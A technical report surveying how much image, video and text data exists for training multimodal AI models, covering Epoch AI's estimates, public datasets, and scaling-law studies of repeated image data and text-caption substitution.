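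This is why a token count is a poor measure of information. The encoder's designer chooses the number of codes per picture, and a model doesn't learn proportionally more from more codes. Neighbouring patches of blue sky, for example, are nearly identical, so a model that has seen one gains little from the next. But too few codes lose important details. The 22-token version of a picture holds 352 bits, or 44 bytes, enough to store about 44 letters. It might capture that a photograph shows a dog on a beach, but it can't hold the text of an invoice. The value of an image therefore depends on what the model has to learn from it.

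Video is also hard to count because one second looks much like the next. Epoch AI noted that a high-resolution photograph takes up about 2 megabytes and an hour of high-definition video about 1 gigabyte. A second of video therefore takes up roughly 0.3 megabytes, a seventh as much as a photograph. If file size were the right guide, a second of video would be worth about 3 tokens, compared with 22 for an image, and the 10 trillion seconds of video would add 30 trillion tokens instead of 220 trillion.

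A developer has to use the same number of tokens per image to calculate both supply and demand. At 22 tokens per image instead of 196, the example run in the first section would need 82 billion captioned images instead of 9 billion. Using fewer tokens per image reduces the stock measured in tokens and increases the number of images each run needs, so it is often safer to compare image counts.

Developers also mix images with text, so the text can run out long before the images. According to Epoch AI, images made up 37% of the training data for Chameleon and 17% for Alibaba's Qwen-VL. At Chameleon's ratio, a dataset with all 500 trillion text tokens would include about 290 trillion image tokens. At 1,024 tokens per image, that is fewer than 300 billion images, or about 3% of the 10 trillion. Epoch AI acknowledges that visual data would have to far outweigh text in the mix to greatly expand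 the supply of training data.

### From 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion

Epoch AI's final estimate covers text, images, video and audio together. Epoch AI gave each uncertain input a range, sampled from those ranges many times, and reported an 80% interval for the tokens available by 2030. The interval is 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens in the summary, but 450 trillion to 23 quadrillion in the body of the analysis. The corresponding training runs would use 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 FLOP. These figures fit the body's token range better, since 0.3·D², where D is the number of tokens, is 6×10^28 for 450 trillion tokens but only 5×10^28 for 400 trillion.

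To show how the top of the range could come about, Epoch AI worked through an example:

1. The indexed web holds 2 quadrillion tokens of text, four times the central estimate.
2. The internet holds 40 trillion images and seconds of video, twice the central estimate. At 100 tokens each, they come to 4 quadrillion tokens, for a total of 6 quadrillion.
3. The stock doubles by 2030, to 12 quadrillion.
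4. Filtering for quality removes 80%, which leaves 2.4 quadrillion.
5. Models train on what is left for ten epochs, which counts as 24 quadrillion, or roughly 20 quadrillion.

The last step raises the estimate most. It generously counts the tenth pass over an image as worth as much as the first, although a model learns less from each repetition. Without repetition, the example ends at 2.4 quadrillion tokens and a run of about 2×10^30 FLOP, a hundredth of the compute. The third step is also optimistic, because doubling between 2024 and 2030 requires growth of 12% a year, whereas Epoch AI expects public text to grow by about 7%.

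The filtering step may be too lenient for images. Epoch AI's 80% discard rate comes from text, where FineWeb, a well-known cleaned collection, discarded about 85%. The selected subset of DataComp, a public pool of captioned images, keeps only 11% of the pool. Keeping 11% instead of 20% would cut the example to about 13 quadrillion tokens.

The range spans a factor of 50 in data and several thousand in compute, because compute grows with the square of the data. Epoch AI called data the most uncertain of the four bottlenecks it studied. It expected electric power to limit training first and chip supply next, with runs of about 2×10^29 FLOP feasible by 2030. A compute-optimal run of that size needs about 820 trillion tokens. If text stayed at 500 trillion, images and video would have to supply the other 320 trillion, or 16 tokens for each of the 20 trillion items. If text grew by half by 2030,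 as Epoch AI expects, 3 tokens each would be enough. So on Epoch AI's central figures, power would limit training before data does, even under pessimistic assumptions about images. Mixture-of-experts models weaken this conclusion somewhat, since Epoch AI thinks they could exhaust the stock with as little as a tenth of the compute.

Epoch AI's view had changed little by 2025. Its report *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, says that a shift towards multimodal and synthetic data may be necessary as good human-written text becomes scarce, and that finding enough data should be possible.

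### Newer counts

Every YouTube video's address contains an 11-character code. *TubeStats and TokStats* (Zheng, Keeney and colleagues, 2026) estimates the total number of videos by trying random codes and measuring the share that lead to a video. There are quintillions of possible codes, so trying them one at a time would take far too long. But YouTube's search engine also indexes the part of a code before a hyphen, so one query can cover many codes, and a sample takes a few hours.

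This work produced the estimate of 14 billion videos in Epoch AI's footnote. *There Are 14 Billion Videos on YouTube* (McGrady, 2024), by a member of the team, explains that the figure covers only public videos. On 30 December 2025, the research firm Omdia counted 29 billion videos, about twice as many, with a total length of 280,000 years, according to *YouTube expected to reach 30 billion videos by early 2026* (Cyprus Mail, 2026).

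The number of videos doubled, but total footage barely changed. Omdia's 280,000 years are 8.8 trillion seconds, close to Epoch AI's 8.6 trillion. The average video in Omdia's count lasts about five minutes, half as long as in the earlier sample. Omdia attributes the surge in videos partly to Shorts, YouTube's format for brief clips, which would explain part of the drop in average length. But two years of uploads at Villalobos and colleagues' rate should have added about 2 trillion seconds, so the two counts probably also differ in method. Either way, the newer count gives no reason to raise the estimate of video data.

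*TubeCensus* (2026) tried to list YouTube's videos instead of estimating their number. It collected 106 million channels, mostly from captures in the Internet Archive, and checked a sample of 34,000 of them in October 2025. The sampled channels averaged 46 videos each, which implies 4.4 to 5.3 billion videos across all the channels collected. The paper calculates that this is 30% to 36% of YouTube's videos, using the older total, but it would be 15% to 18% of Omdia's 29 billion.

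Images are harder to count because they are scattered over millions of websites and billions of phones, with no common set of addresses to sample from. The estimates of 4.4 and 10 trillion therefore still depend on surveys and forecasts of how many pictures people take and share.

### What the large collections hold

Public datasets contain a tiny part of this stock. LAION-5B (2022), from the German non-profit LAION, holds 5.85 billion image–caption pairs. DataComp (2023) has a pool of 12.8 billion pairs and a recommended subset of 1.4 billion. Two collections from 2024 consist of documents that interleave images and text. OmniCorpus has 8.6 billion images and 1.7 trillion text tokens, and MINT-1T has 3.4 billion images and 1 trillion text tokens.

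| Collection | Images | Share of 10 trillion | Image tokens at 22 each | Image tokens at 1,024 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINT-1T | 3.4 billion | 0.03% | 0.07 trillion | 3.5 trillion |
| LAION-5B | 5.85 billion | 0.06% | 0.13 trillion | 6.0 trillion |
| OmniCorpus | 8.6 billion | 0.09% | 0.19 trillion | 8.8 trillion |
| DataComp (full pool) | 12.8 billion | 0.13% | 0.28 trillion | 13 trillion |

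The rows can't be added together to get a total, because all four datasets draw heavily on Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and probably share many images. LAION-5B and DataComp distribute links instead of images, so they shrink as websites take the images down.

The gap between billions and trillions exists because a collection of image–caption pairs can only include pictures that are on public pages and have text attached. LAION's team started from more than 50 billion images with alt text, about 0.5% of 10 trillion. They then used a CLIP model to score how well each text matched its picture, and discarded about 90% of the pairs. Most of the 10 trillion photographs would have been excluded before this filtering because nobody wrote anything about them.

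Captioned images are therefore much closer to running short than images in general. The full DataComp pool would cover the 9 billion images in the first section's example, LAION-5B about two thirds of them, and DataComp's recommended selection about 15%. Companies also have private collections and can repeat public data or generate captions, so these datasets don't set a hard limit. But the run in that example takes about 10^26 FLOP, only about twice Epoch AI's 2024 figure for the largest runs to date.

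### Why little video comes with usable text

Video collections are even smaller. HowTo100M (2019) contains 136 million short clips from 1.2 million instructional videos. InternVid (2023) contains about 7 million videos totaling 760,000 hours, or 2.7 billion seconds, which is roughly 0.03% of the footage on YouTube.

Video is plentiful, but the text that comes with it seldom describes what is on the screen. A title and a few tags apply to the whole video rather than to a particular moment, and often there is even less text than that. YouTube's records don't consistently give a video's language, so Zheng and colleagues had to run a speech recognition model on the audio to identify it. Many uploaders seem to be addressing friends or family, who need no explanation. About two thirds of YouTube videos have fewer than 150 views, so most uploaders have little reason to write a careful description.

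Villalobos and colleagues suggest that the useful information in videos might be "overwhelmingly in the spoken words", but a speech transcript only teaches a vision-language model about images if people talk about what the camera shows. HowTo100M reports that in 51% of 400 clips checked by hand, the narration mentioned at least one object or action visible in the clip. Its instructional videos should be among the best cases, since the narrator is usually explaining what their hands are doing. The words probably correspond much less closely to the pictures in a vlog or a football match with music over it. This is why InternVid uses captions written by models for its clips.

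YouTube footage is also becoming harder to collect. The site increasingly slows or blocks automated queries, which Zheng and colleagues attribute partly to companies scraping it to train AI models. A change in how it streams video has also made the usual download tools unreliable. Google owns YouTube and doesn't face these obstacles, so it has much easier access than its competitors to the largest known stock of video. According to Omdia's Daoud Jackson in the Cyprus Mail article, YouTube's content forms the backbone of the video data that Google uses to train Gemini.

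## Scaling-law experiments on new and repeated image data

To measure how much a model gains from one more image, or from a second pass over images it has already seen, researchers train many models that differ in size, amount of data and number of epochs, then fit a scaling law to the results. Even an accurate count of the world's images would not show these gains. Khandelwal and colleagues ran these experiments on text, images and audio together, in 268 training runs.

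All their models are mixtures-of-experts. In every layer, a router sends each token to 2 of 16 expert networks, and one more expert handles every token. The team varied only the width of the layers, which gave six model sizes between 457 million and 8.3 billion parameters. The largest model uses about 2.6 billion of its parameters for each token. The longest runs used 150 billion tokens, and all the runs together took roughly 300,000 GPU-hours.

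The Emu3.5 tokenizer turned each image into codes from a vocabulary of 131,000, and the models learned to predict these codes along with words and audio codes. Half of the image data put the image before its caption and half put it after, so the models learned both to describe images and to generate them.

Some models trained on only one type of data, such as 5 to 25 billion image tokens. Others trained on the same range of image tokens plus enough text to reach 100 billion tokens in total. To test repetition, the team took 5 billion unique image tokens, showed each one to the model one to five times, and again added text to reach 100 billion. If the tokenizer uses about 1,000 tokens per picture, as Chameleon's does, those 5 billion tokens come from roughly 5 million pictures.

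### The formula for images

The law keeps the three parts of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula but has separate constants for text, images and audio. For images it is

L = E + A / [N·e^(c(1−h))]^α + B / [U·φ(r)·e^T]^β

N is the total number of parameters, h is the share of training tokens that are image tokens, U is the number of unique image tokens, and r is the number of epochs over them. For a model trained only on images for one epoch, the extra factors all equal 1 and the formula is the standard law.

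The factor e^(c(1−h)) accounts for capacity sharing. A model that also learns text and audio has fewer of its parameters available for images, and the constant c measures the size of this effect. It is −0.85 for images, −0.46 for text and −1.87 for audio. When images make up 10% of the tokens, the factor is 0.47, so on images the 8.3-billion-parameter model performs like a 3.9-billion-parameter model trained only on images. Khandelwal and colleagues counted which experts handled which tokens and found that text and images used the same experts in almost the same proportions, so the mixture-of-experts design did not avoid this sharing by giving images their own experts.

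The data term corrects the number of unique tokens in two ways. φ(r) converts several epochs over the same images into an equivalent amount of new data. T adds up the helpful and harmful effects of the text and audio in the mix on images, and the total effect in this fit was harmful.

The team tested the law on three runs left out of the fit, including a 12.6-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens. Eight of the nine predicted losses were within 2.6% of the measured ones. This test is less demanding than it sounds, because most of the loss is the floor E, which the formula gets right easily. The worst image prediction was off by 1.7% of the total loss, but by about 13% of the part that training can reduce.

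### What new images are worth

The data exponent β is 0.51 for images and 0.34 for text. Doubling the unique image tokens therefore reduces the data term by 30% (2^−0.51 ≈ 0.70), while doubling the text reduces the text's data term by 21%. With a tenth of the images, the data term is 3.2 times as large, compared with 2.2 times for a tenth of the text.

The effect on the total loss is much smaller. The image loss of the 12.6-billion-parameter model was 6.42, and E for images is 5.67, so the loss could fall by at most 0.75. Even if all of that came from too little data, doubling the images would lower the loss by 0.22, or 3.5%.

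The size exponent α is 0.50 in the paper's main results and 0.57 in its robustness checks. Both values are close to β, so the best plan increases parameters and image tokens at about the same rate. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) instead found vision to be "significantly more data-hungry than language", which would mean that a larger share of extra compute should go to image data. Its experiments trained on images by diffusion, in which the model learns to remove noise from a picture.

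The steep exponent for images is also uncertain. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated β for images at between 0.59 and 0.83 when they fitted the law only to their smaller models, and at 0.51 when they included the largest. Shukor and colleagues had earlier estimated it at 0.34, the same as for text, for dense models, in which every token uses all the parameters. Doubling the images removes 21% of the data term if β is 0.34, compared with 30% if it is 0.51.

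### What repeated images are worth

The formula for repetition is

φ(r) = 1 + R*·(1 − e^(−(r−1)/R*))

The first epoch counts as 1, and each later epoch adds less than the one before. The total, φ, never exceeds 1 + R*, so all the repeats together are worth at most R* epochs of new data. For images, the fitted R* is 1.00, so repeating a set of images can do no more than doubling the set with new images would. For audio, R* is 1.76.

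Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, had fitted the same formula to text and got an R* of about 15. They trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained for a single pass over 178 billion. The common rule that text can be repeated about four times with almost no increase in loss comes from this result. Gains continued until around 16 passes and then nearly stopped.

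The table shows what the two formulas imply.

| Epochs | Images: total worth, in epochs of new data | Images: worth of the last epoch | Text: total worth, in epochs of new data | Text: worth of the last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| 2 | 1.63 | 63% | 1.97 | 97% |
| 3 | 1.86 | 23% | 2.87 | 91% |
| 4 | 1.95 | 9% | 3.72 | 85% |
| 5 | 1.98 | 3% | 4.51 | 79% |
| 10 | 2.00 | under 0.1% | 7.77 | 57% |

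The effect is visible in the losses before any fitting. In models with more than half a billion parameters, five passes over 5 billion image tokens (25 billion training tokens in total) gave a worse image loss than one pass over 15 billion unique tokens. By the formula, the five passes were equivalent to 9.9 billion unique tokens. The text loss hardly changed with the number of image repeats.

The estimate of R* is fairly stable. Refits that left out some of the runs or model sizes gave average values between 1.0 and 1.3, so training repeatedly on the same images is worth at most 2.0 to 2.3 epochs of new images. Removing φ from the law increases its typical error by about half.

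These experiments all measured loss, not scores on questions about images. *Should VLMs be Pre-trained with Image Data?* (2025) measured benchmark scores while fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter model on instructions about images. The model's vision scores kept improving after the first epoch, but both its vision and text scores fell after the fourth.

### Why text seemed to last longer

The R* values of 1 for images and 15 for text suggest that images lose their training value much faster than text when repeated. Part of the gap is probably due to experimental design, because the image runs had far less unique data relative to model size.

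Several studies of text have found that this ratio matters. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained text models with 23 to 361 million parameters and compared every repeated run with a run of the same length on new text. The extra loss from repetition depended almost entirely on a single number:

z = (r − 1)·N/U

The variable z is the number of extra epochs divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter. The extra loss grew nearly in proportion to z, whatever the size of the model.

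In Khandelwal and colleagues' repetition tests, the smallest model had about 11 unique image tokens per parameter, and the largest had 0.6. Muennighoff and colleagues' 8.7-billion-parameter model had 5 unique text tokens per parameter when it trained for four epochs. If this ratio matters for images as it does for text, repetition should have hurt the smallest image models little and the largest a lot, and it did. In the two smallest models, two passes over 5 billion image tokens were almost as good as one pass over 10 billion, and the gap widened as the models grew.

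The formula for φ ignores model size, so the value of 1.00 is an average over six sizes. Fitting only the five smaller models gave 1.27, and adding the largest lowered it to 1.00. A larger model trained on the same 5 billion tokens would presumably gain less from repeats. But developers who train larger models usually have more data too. Chai and Xiong trained models of different sizes on the same 1 billion tokens and found that the best number of epochs fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to about 4 at 2 billion. When they increased the data in step with the model, the best number stayed close to 4 on web text. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) supports this result with a mathematical analysis of linear regression, a simpler model, and with experiments on language models. So the limit of two epochs might be too strict for a developer with trillions of image tokens.

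Repeating text doesn't always work well either. Chai and Xiong found that the second epoch was worth 87% to 102% as much as new text. But at ordinary ratios of training tokens to parameters, the average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of new ones after four or five epochs. At 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten. In about a quarter of the runs they could check, the model ended up worse than if training had stopped after one epoch. φ can't describe such cases, because it never falls.

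In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) added a penalty to the scaling law's predicted loss that grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per unique token. They then trained the models that each law predicted would be best for 500 million unique tokens and 2×10^19 FLOP. The law without repetition led to a model with 700 million parameters trained for 10 epochs, Muennighoff and colleagues' law to 950 million parameters and 7 epochs, and the law with the penalty to 2.2 billion parameters and 3 epochs. The largest model had the lowest perplexity, at 17.7, compared with 19.3 and 20.4 for the others. So a developer who is short of data but has spare compute should eventually use it to train a larger model for fewer epochs.

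### Mixtures-of-experts and repetition

The router may also have made repetition look worse, since each expert sees only some of the tokens and could memorise them sooner. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared dense text models with mixtures-of-experts that use the same number of parameters per token. At 80 million parameters per token, repeating the text eight times did little harm to the dense models, while repetition began to harm the mixtures-of-experts at four. The mixtures-of-experts started out better, but by 32 repeats they were worse than the dense models. The harm depended on the total number of parameters, including those not used for a given token.

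Khandelwal and colleagues cite this result as a possible reason why the gains from repeating their images saturated so quickly. It can't explain the whole difference between images and text, because text in a mixture-of-experts model could still be usefully repeated more times than their images.

*When Data Is Scarce* (2026) reports that sparse training, in which a model uses only some of its parameters, delays the point at which repeated text stops helping. This appears to contradict Jha and colleagues' result, probably because the two studies make different comparisons. Jha and colleagues kept the number of parameters per token fixed, so their sparse models had more parameters in total. *When Data Is Scarce* describes its models by the size of the corresponding dense model, so a sparser one has fewer active parameters and less room to memorise its data.

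Changing the training recipe can recover some of the loss. Jha and colleagues found that mixtures-of-experts could beat dense models even beyond 64 repeats when trained with strong regularisation, which makes memorisation harder, for example by ignoring random parts of the network or of the output at each step. No method fully made up for the missing data. Lovelace and colleagues cut their repetition penalty by about 70% by using ten times the usual weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero. The R* of 1.00 was therefore measured with one recipe and could be higher with another.

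### Seeing the same picture differently

Repeating training data does less harm when the model doesn't see exactly the same thing each time. Chai and Xiong tested this for text by splitting the same sentences into different tokens on each pass. This made the loss slightly worse for up to four epochs, but from 4 to 16 epochs the loss rose by only 0.054 bits per byte, compared with 0.218 with fixed tokens.

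The training task can also provide variety. A diffusion language model learns to restore corrupted text, and the corruption can differ on every pass. According to *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), such models did as well on repeated text as on new text for up to 100 epochs, while models that predict the next word stopped improving much sooner. Khandelwal and colleagues' models predicted the next image code, so a two-epoch limit may not apply to models that learn images by diffusion.

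Image encoders can be trained on the same pictures far more times. Barseghyan, Vanyan and colleagues (2026), in *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation*, trained encoders without text. In self-distillation, a network learns to match the output of a second, slowly changing network that is given a different view of the same picture, such as another crop or a version with altered colours. The team fixed the total number of pictures shown in training, counting repeats, and varied how many of them were different. They then tested the encoders on classification tasks.

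The results depended on the type of picture:

- On Maxar, a collection of 51 million satellite image tiles, a random 1.5% of the tiles gave an average accuracy of 92.2%, compared with 89.1% for the full set. Each tile in the small set appeared about 270 times.
- On ImageNet, a carefully chosen set of 1.3 million photographs of objects, using half of the pictures lowered accuracy by 4.7 percentage points after 100 million presentations.
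- On YFCC15M, 15 million photographs from a web collection, a quarter of the pictures did about as well as all of them after 400 million presentations, although each picture appeared more than 100 times.

The 51 million satellite tiles often show the same places, so most of them add little. ImageNet is much less redundant, and dropping half of it removes things the encoder would have learned. The usable number of epochs therefore depends on the collection's variety as well as its token count. Barseghyan and colleagues ran each setting only once, and they didn't test encoders that learn from captions, which many vision-language models use. Still, their results suggest that a shortage of unique pictures limits the encoder less than it limits a model that learns to predict image codes. Random crops might help such a model too, if its tokenizer turned each crop into different codes.

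### Ten epochs of images

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* assumes in its high-end case that ten epochs multiply the stock of data by ten. With an R* of 1, ten epochs multiply the effective stock of images by only two. After filtering, the high-end case has 2.4 quadrillion tokens, of which about 1.6 quadrillion are visual and 0.8 quadrillion are text. The visual tokens would be worth 3.2 quadrillion after ten epochs instead of 16 quadrillion. By Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, the text would be worth 6.2 quadrillion instead of 8 quadrillion.

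The total is about 9 quadrillion tokens, not 24 quadrillion. Since compute grows with the square of the data, the largest compute-optimal run would use about a sixth as much compute. Chai and Xiong's results would lower the total further, because at ordinary ratios of tokens to parameters, repeated text has lost more than half its value by ten epochs. The text would then be worth less than 4.4 quadrillion tokens, and the total would be less than 8 quadrillion.

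This correction affects only the top of Epoch AI's range. It doesn't change the last section's comparison of power and data, which used Epoch AI's central figures for the stock and counted no repetition.

### A plan for 15 trillion tokens

To show how a developer could use the law, Khandelwal and colleagues worked out the best data mix for a hypothetical model with 120 billion parameters, 29 billion of them active for each token. The developer can train on up to 15 trillion tokens and has 15 trillion unique text tokens, 1 trillion unique image tokens and 0.5 trillion unique audio tokens. The best mix minimises the average reducible loss, with text, images and audio weighted equally.

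| Data | Unique tokens available | Tokens used in training | Epochs | Worth in new tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 15 trillion | 9.7 trillion | less than 1 | 9.7 trillion |
| Images | 1 trillion | 2.6 trillion | 2.6 | 1.8 trillion |
| Audio | 0.5 trillion | 2.7 trillion | 5.3 | 1.3 trillion |

The best plan leaves more than 5 trillion text tokens unused and uses that part of the budget to repeat images and audio. At 2.6 epochs, one more repeated image token is worth only a fifth of a new one. But under the scaling law, repeats also increase the model capacity available for images, which helps explain why the plan goes beyond two epochs. Showing the images 2.6 times raises their share of the training tokens from 7% to 17%, which raises that capacity from 45% to 50% of the model.

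In this example, image data limits the model. If the developer found another trillion unique image tokens and still trained on 2.6 trillion image tokens in total, the images would be equivalent to 2.5 trillion new tokens instead of 1.8 trillion, and the data term of the image loss would fall by about 16%. Another trillion text tokens would change nothing, because the developer already has more text than the plan uses. Compute is also a limit, because the budget is fixed at 15 trillion tokens and every repeated image token replaces a text token that would have lowered the text loss.

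The shortage in the example is of usable image data, not of pictures in the world. At about 1,000 tokens per picture, 1 trillion tokens is roughly 1 billion pictures. That is fewer than the 1.4 billion in DataComp's recommended selection and a ten-thousandth of Epoch AI's figure of 10 trillion. A developer with access to a larger clean collection would not need to repeat any images.

The exact numbers are not very reliable because the model is 14 times larger than any in the fit and the run is 100 times longer. The developer has about 8 unique image tokens per parameter, which is much closer to the ratio for the smallest models in the experiments than for the largest. In those small models, two passes over the same data were nearly as good as new data, so the law may underestimate the benefit of repeating data here.

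The best mix of text and images also depends on the objective. A developer who cares mainly about text answers would give the text loss more weight and use more text. The image loss combines describing pictures with drawing them, and it is above 6, compared with about 2.5 for text, mostly because image codes are hard to predict. When Khandelwal and colleagues fitted the two tasks separately, text in the mix helped the model describe pictures but hurt its ability to draw them. Leaving a third of the text unused might therefore be a mistake for a vision-language model that only reads images. The team didn't fit a separate R* for describing pictures, so how quickly repeated images lose their value for that task is unknown.

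The plan also treats data as free up to a fixed limit, whereas developers can often buy more. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant (2026) derived a law with separate terms for a model that is too small, one that has trained too briefly and one that has overfitted its data, and tested it on vision and language models. As the price of data rises, the cheapest way to reach a given loss shifts towards smaller collections and more epochs. Under Khandelwal and colleagues' formula, a developer can save little on images this way. Two passes over a collection are worth one pass over a collection 1.63 times as large, so a developer using two passes needs about 61% as many unique images but 23% more image tokens in training. A third pass would reduce the unique images needed only to 54%, while raising the image tokens in training to 61% more than with new images alone.

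## Whether text and unpaired images can replace image–text pairs

In the 15-trillion-token plan at the end of the last section, the developer repeats scarce image data and leaves more than 5 trillion text tokens unused. How much a shortage of image–text pairs limits the model depends on how well it can learn the same things from text alone and from the trillions of photographs that nobody has captioned.

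### The exchange rate between text and captions

Liew and colleagues measured this for text. They trained models with 189 million to 3.5 billion parameters, each with a ready-made image encoder, and fitted a law for how well the models predict captions:

L = L₀ + A/(D_cap + w·D_text)^α − S

D_cap is the number of caption tokens, and D_text is the number of plain-text tokens. The exchange rate w is the number of caption tokens that one text token is worth. S is an extra drop in caption loss that grows with the share of captions in the current training mix.

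To estimate w, the team trained copies of a model on plain text for different lengths of time and then switched each copy to captions. The copies' loss curves nearly matched one another and the curve of a model that had started with captions, so training on text had given them almost no head start in captioning images. The team then fitted w and the formula's other constants together to the measured losses, which gave a w of 0.013. The formula was about as accurate on runs left out of the fit as on the others.

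At that rate, it takes 77 text tokens to match one caption token. The example run in the first section used 18 trillion tokens, a tenth of them from captioned images. The other 16.2 trillion would be equivalent to 0.21 trillion caption tokens, or 12% more caption data. Replacing the 1.8 trillion caption tokens entirely would take about 140 trillion text tokens, nearly half of Epoch AI's estimate of the stock of public text.

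Interleaved documents do better. From runs that mixed all three kinds of data, the team estimated that an interleaved token is worth 0.18 of a caption token. This rate is rough: it improved most of the predictions for mixtures with a lot of interleaved data but made one clearly worse. A model can predict much of an interleaved page without using the pictures, and a 1-billion-parameter model trained on interleaved documents alone predicted the answers to questions about scanned documents less well with the image than without it.

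### Why text can hurt image learning and help image understanding

Khandelwal and colleagues used a formula that multiplies the value of the model's image data by e^(v·h), rather than counting text as a smaller amount of image data. Here h is the share of training tokens that are text, and the transfer coefficient v is positive if text helps and negative if it hurts. They estimated v at −0.58 for the effect of text on images, so when 90% of the tokens are text, 100 image tokens are worth only as much as 59 would be without text.

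The −0.58 coefficient covers both of the models' image tasks, describing images and drawing them. When the team fitted the tasks separately, the coefficient was +0.40 for describing and −0.72 for drawing. With 90% text, 100 image tokens are worth 143 for describing and 52 for drawing. Drawing dominates the combined loss because an image has far more codes than its caption has words.

Liew and colleagues' models only read images, so their result should be compared with the +0.40. On that comparison, Liew and colleagues find that text is worth very little, while Khandelwal and colleagues find that it helps. But the two formulas measure slightly different things. Liew and colleagues add text to the caption data at a discount, while Khandelwal and colleagues treat it as making each image more useful. The table shows what 1 image token is worth under each formula as a developer adds text.

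| Text tokens per image token | Worth under Liew and colleagues' rate (0.013) | Worth under Khandelwal and colleagues' coefficient (+0.40) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.22 |
| 9 | 1.12 | 1.43 |
| 19 | 1.25 | 1.46 |
| 99 | 2.29 | 1.49 |

Under both formulas, nine text tokens are worth less than half an image token. Under the second, the gain cannot exceed 49%, however much text the developer adds, and a model with no image data gains nothing from text. The two estimates are also closer than they look, because Khandelwal and colleagues account separately for the model capacity that text takes away from images, and that loss offsets part of the 43% gain. A vision-language model that doesn't draw should therefore benefit from text in its training data, but text extends the supply of pairs only a little.

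### Lower caption loss without better answers

Both results are about loss, and a lower caption loss may not mean better answers about images. Liew and colleagues tested this by changing the order of training while keeping the data fixed, at about 31 billion tokens of text and 25 billion of captions. Under their law, the order doesn't affect the term with the exchange rate, since the totals are the same, but it does affect S, which is largest when the captions come last and aren't mixed with text. So training on all the text first should give the lowest caption loss, and mixing the two from the start should give the lowest text loss.

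The losses behaved as the law predicted, but the benchmark scores did not follow the caption loss. Untuned models can't reliably follow instructions, so for MME (yes-or-no questions about images) and GQA (multiple-choice questions about scenes), the team turned each question into statements and checked whether the model gave the true one the highest probability. For DocVQA, which asks about documents, the table gives the model's perplexity on the correct answer, where lower is better.

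| Model and order of training | Caption loss | Text loss | MME | GQA | DocVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300M, mixed from the start | 1.149 | 3.41 | 67.0% | 41.0% | 3.88 |
| 300M, text for the first 43%, then mixed | 1.049 | 3.53 | 68.8% | 39.7% | 3.78 |
| 300M, all text, then all captions | 0.990 | 6.31 | 67.7% | 38.7% | 3.95 |
| 1B, mixed from the start | 0.966 | 3.03 | 70.6% | 41.3% | 3.10 |
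| 1B, text for the first 43%, then mixed | 0.903 | 3.16 | 70.9% | 41.6% | 2.67 |
| 1B, all text, then all captions | 0.871 | 5.85 | 68.4% | 42.1% | 2.80 |

Putting all the captions last lowered the smaller model's caption loss as much as adding 39 billion caption tokens would have, which would have more than doubled its caption data. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the same change had the same effect as adding 23 billion. Yet the MME and GQA scores moved by a point or two in either direction, about what chance would produce on a test of this size. Caption loss alone would suggest that these models badly needed more captions, but the benchmarks give little sign of that.

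Liew and colleagues suggest that answering a question about an image takes both vision and language, so a gain in one doesn't help if the other gets worse. Text loss nearly doubled when the models finished on captions alone. Their explanation is probably incomplete, because in the middle rows caption loss is 7% to 9% lower than with mixing from the start, while text loss is only about 4% higher. DocVQA and MME scores improved at both model sizes, but MME rose by less than two points, and GQA fell in the smaller model. Loss is still informative when text and caption loss fall together. The larger model had lower losses on both and did better on nearly every test.

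### Text and benchmark scores

Text looks more useful when researchers measure benchmark scores instead of caption loss. Han, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, trained models from scratch on 50 billion tokens of image data plus 0 to 200 billion tokens of text. They then fine-tuned every model on the same 7 million instructions and tested it on 16 benchmarks. Scores on image questions rose steadily with the amount of text, most of all on questions that require outside knowledge or reading text and charts. The trend also appeared in models that took in raw pixels without a pretrained encoder, so it doesn't depend on the captions used to train such an encoder.

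These models also had more total training as the text grew, so the experiment shows that text complements pairs. A second set of runs comes closer to testing substitution because the total stayed at 1 trillion tokens. With 10% text, 45% data for describing images and 45% for drawing them, the average score on image questions was 32.7. With 50% text and 25% for each image task, the score was 37.0, although the model saw just over half as much data for describing images. Most of the gain came by 20% text, where the score was 36.1.

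The text probably replaced repeated pairs in these runs. The team had about 350 million captioned images at 256 tokens each, or 90 billion image tokens, so 450 billion tokens of description data would mean showing each image four or five times. Repeated images quickly become less useful, as the last section showed. Replacing pairs with text might work less well for a developer who still had unused pairs.

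Training on text helps with some questions because they depend little on the image. A question about a chart in a biology textbook tests reading and vision, but also arithmetic and biology, which are easier to learn from text. Text can therefore raise a benchmark score without improving the model's vision. This is the main reason studies of caption loss and studies of benchmark scores differ on how much image–text pairs are needed.

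### When to introduce images

Han and colleagues argue that models should see images early in training. They trained models on text alone for 0 to 800 billion tokens, then on an even mix of text and image data up to a total of 1 trillion. The later a model started on images, the lower it scored on most image tests. But models that started later also saw less image data, from 500 billion tokens for the earliest down to 100 billion for the latest, so the experiment can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of quantity.

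*Should VLMs be Pre-trained with Image Data?* found nearly the opposite. It took versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter language model from different points in its training on 4.3 trillion text tokens, trained each on 28 billion more tokens, 10% of them captions, and then fine-tuned it. Versions with more text training did better on image tasks, up to 80% of the way through the text training. Introducing images at that point beat waiting until the text training was complete by about 2% on average, though some of the difference could be because the fully trained model had to restart with a higher learning rate. The best share of image data was 10% to 20%, and training on captions alone sharply reduced both image and text performance.

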